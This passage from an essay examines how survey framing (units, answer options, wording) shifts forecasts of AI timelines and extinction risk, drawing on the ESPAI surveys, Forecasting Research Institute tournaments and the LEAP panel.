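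The fixed-probabilities question may also lead people to take HLMI's arrival for granted. Asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will be, and respondents may then answer a slightly different question: if HLMI arrives, when? Suppose the typical respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that it never does. Dividing the fixed-years medians by the remaining 0.6 gives the chances on the assumption that it does arrive:

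| Years from the survey | Fixed-years median | Divided by 0.6 | Fixed-probabilities group, by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 17% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 83% | 77% |

The last two columns are fairly close. The match at 20 years isn't evidence for this explanation, since 40% was chosen to produce it. That figure also seems high for people who work on AI. But unlike the previous two explanations, this one predicts a gap at early dates as well as late ones. It would be easy to test by first asking everyone for the chance that HLMI never arrives.

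### Which framing is more accurate?

In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which framing was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The HLMI forecasts can't be checked yet, but those for some of the survey's narrower milestones can.

If a milestone arrives early, that is evidence for whichever framing produced the earlier date, which in ESPAI is usually fixed probabilities. But a single early arrival is weak evidence. The published milestone forecasts combine both framings, and a distant 50% point doesn't rule out an early success. The 2023 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, which still leaves some chance of success in the first few. A framing that led people to name early dates for no good reason would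 also look accurate when progress is fast.

Which forecasts look more accurate can depend on when they are scored. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if the milestones had been expected sooner by the same factor. So in early 2023, a method that produced much earlier dates would have done worse.

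By late 2026 the errors were in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they did better than both the public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. Neither Levermore nor Todd directly compared fixed-year questions with fixed-probability ones.

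The 2023 data could show which framing has been more accurate so far. Respondents forecast 39 tasks, with around 250 estimates for each, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers. Researchers could score each framing separately on the tasks that AI can now do and on those it still can't. But 39 tasks would provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same general advances in AI make many of them possible at around the same time. A fair test of the two framings would need forecasts from several unrelated fields, including some where progress was slower than people expected.

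## Do units, options and wording also move forecasts of AI risk and progress?

Changes in units and wording have moved some forecasts much further than the switch between fixed years and fixed probabilities did. In the most extreme case, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. But these comparisons vary in quality. When a survey asked AI researchers about extinction in several wordings, their answers were similar.

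### Percentages and "1 in X"

The factor of 750,000 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. In 2022 it ran a tournament on global risks for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023), the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

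It then put a different version of the question to the same pool of people. This time they first saw ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
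| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. Everyone got the percentage version first, and the second version changed both the unit and the examples, so their effects can't be separated. People may also have taken the second request, with its list of tiny probabilities, as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

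The examples affect people's answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey that left out the examples with the lowest probabilities. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have used the examples as a response scale, with the bottom end meaning "very unlikely". Karger wasn't sure whether such people misjudge small probabilities or just mean that the risk is very low.

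The unit could also matter by itself. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that people usually see percentages used for substantial chances, as in elections, and "1 in X" for tiny ones, as in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might then write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may also misread "1 in X", taking 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made that mistake while filling in X would have reported a lower risk the more worried they were.

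Researchers could separate the effects of the two changes by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. They could also test accuracy on risks with known rates, such as death from a bee sting. Karger mentions early results from a few hundred people in which some ways of asking about small probabilities produced more accurate answers than others.

Not everyone at the institute would call this a framing effect. The result came up in a dispute that began when Yarrow (2025) criticized a later survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. An author of that survey replied that Yarrow was confusing a problem of measuring small probabilities with framing, which is mainly about how a question is phrased. The two versions asked for the same probability, so the difference is a framing effect in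 the broad sense used here. But if it arises because people can't express very small chances, there is no reason to expect a forecast of 40% to change by a similar factor.

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tested whether experts would shift too. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among specialists, most of whom had already thought through their views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would still be large. A 1,000-fold reduction would lower the AI specialists' median for extinction caused by AI from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

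Grace and colleagues offer some evidence that inexperience with small probabilities isn't the only reason experts' estimates are high. In their survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This evidence is weak, though, because people who find a risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

### Numeric ranges

The forecasting research closest to the 1985 television experiment comes from economics. Some central banks ask people to forecast inflation by dividing 100% among a set of ranges. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, offers ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023), Becker, Duersch and Eife changed the ranges but kept the question's wording the same. The forecasts shifted in the same direction as the ranges, and became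 narrower or wider when the ranges were compressed or expanded. The average forecast could move by several percentage points.

So response-scale effects aren't limited to reports of past behaviour or to questions where people tick a single box. One possible reason is that unsure people start by giving every range the same probability and then adjust too little. If five of the ten ranges are below zero, an even split puts half the probability on falling prices, whatever the person thinks about the economy.

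Part of the change in an average can also come from the calculation itself, because analysts have to assume where in each range the probability lies. They can avoid this problem by comparing the total probability above a boundary that both sets of ranges share, as with television.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Options can be descriptions instead of numbers. LEAP, the survey that Yarrow criticised, regularly collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. One 2025 question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can also plan and book a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI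 outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

Yarrow argued that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and could anchor people's answers. The list had no option for stagnation. The television viewers seem to have treated their answer options as information. A panelist who likewise took the list as a guide to what experts consider plausible might conclude that hardly anyone expected less progress than the slow scenario described.

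The survey's author pointed out that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Other questions in the survey allowed for a wider range of outcomes, and some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The "best matching" wording settles what the slow option means, but the choice of scenarios may still have affected the answers. "Up to 2½ hours" also covered every smaller amount of television, and the options still changed what people reported.

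The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought the modest figure for slow suggested that most panelists didn't see that scenario as a very high bar. Yarrow replied that if the slow scenario had received 95%, one could equally have said that panelists had seen past the wording. If any result could be read that way, the 28% is not evidence that the options did no harm.

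Yarrow is right about this. All panelists saw the same three scenarios, so there is nothing to compare their answers with.

A second version of the question could show whether the list of options affected the answers. Suppose the institute randomly gave half the panel a fourth option, in which AI barely improves after 2025. Anyone who expects so little progress would previously have had to choose slow, so the new option should draw only from slow's 28%. Moderate and rapid should keep their combined 72%, and any drop would measure how much the list had mattered. The author said in November 2025 that LEAP would include tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them.

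The eight-hour software jobs now look like an undemanding test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models can complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. These results don't match the scenario exactly, because METR used tasks with checkable answers, while freelance clients may not know quite what they want. The scenario also required AI to be about as reliable as a professional and no more expensive. Still, AI seems to have reached the "slow" level in software about four years early.

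Even if the scenario turns out to be too cautious, reading it may still have pushed panelists' forecasts upwards in 2025. METR's measure stood at only about an hour in March of that year, so eight hours was a substantial advance on what they had seen. Software is also just one part of the scenario, and progress there is weak evidence about robots and dishwashers.

### Shares of a vote reported as probabilities

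Separately, the institute's report presented the LEAP percentages as the probability of each scenario, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. Asking about a vote let the institute reward accurate answers, because votes can be counted and no official statistic will ever show which scenario fits best.

They are different quantities. Suppose a panelist is certain that the vote will split 30% slow, 45% moderate and 25% rapid. The correct answer for slow is 30%, even though this panelist thinks it has no chance of winning the vote. The two quantities coincide if the vote will be unanimous and people report the average share they expect. Someone who sees a probability p that everyone will choose rapid, and otherwise nobody will, expects an average share of:

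p × 100% + (1 − p) × 0% = p

But the question didn't specify an average. If p is 51%, the most likely share is 100%, and a panelist could reasonably have reported that instead.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The confusion may have affected some answers as well as the write-up. One participating forecaster admitted to misdescribing the question afterwards, and thought this was evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

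### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI asked about full automation in two ways. The HLMI question was about every task. The other question, which Grace and colleagues call "full automation of labor", asked when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. They often gave variants of a question to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, which suggests that they assigned these at random too. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

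| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The main reason to call this a framing effect is that the forecast dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. If respondents connected the two only loosely, their dates for occupations might be somewhat earlier, but not 69 years later. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it.

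However, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who took wars or economic collapse into account would give later dates for occupations, but this could explain most of the gap only if they thought such a disruption very likely.

The occupations question also came at the end of a series, which seems a more promising explanation. Before answering it, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while "every task" may suggest a general level of ability. If so, the difference comes from what the survey made people think about, which is close to what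 most researchers mean by framing.

People may also read the two phrases differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, attribute the gap to a difference in definition and say full automation of labour requires "economic deployment". That is a misreading, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". But if researchers with time to check can read the phrase that way, some respondents probably did too while taking the survey.

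The same respondents also reported how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. This suggests that the occupations question produced the more unusual answer. It doesn't prove that the earlier date is right, since the calculation ignores any acceleration and human-level performance in one area isn't the same as doing everything.

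A better test would give both questions the same instructions and randomly vary whether the list of occupations comes first. Researchers could also ask some people both questions, point out any reversed dates, and see which answer they change.

### Several questions about extinction

Wording made much less difference in ESPAI's questions about the worst outcomes. In 2023 nearly all respondents estimated how likely HLMI was to have various long-run effects, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

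| What the question asked about | Answers | Put the chance at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of HLMI | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The medians were all 5% or 10%. Some variation is reasonable, because the questions describe slightly different events. For example, the version limited to 100 years should get lower answers than the version with no time limit, and it did.

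Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet 51% of those asked about loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about the broader event. The four-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, mentioning a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. The gap is much smaller than the one between tasks and occupations.

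Another change had no detectable effect on how much priority respondents said society should give AI safety research. Before answering, half of them saw a definition of the research with an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and Grace and colleagues combined the two groups.

The extinction answers are therefore fairly stable when the description of the event changes. But all four questions asked for percentages. The college graduates' answers also looked reasonable, and close to the specialists', until the institute showed them examples and asked for "1 in X". ESPAI's results can't show whether AI researchers would have stayed near 5% if they had been given examples and asked for answers in that form.
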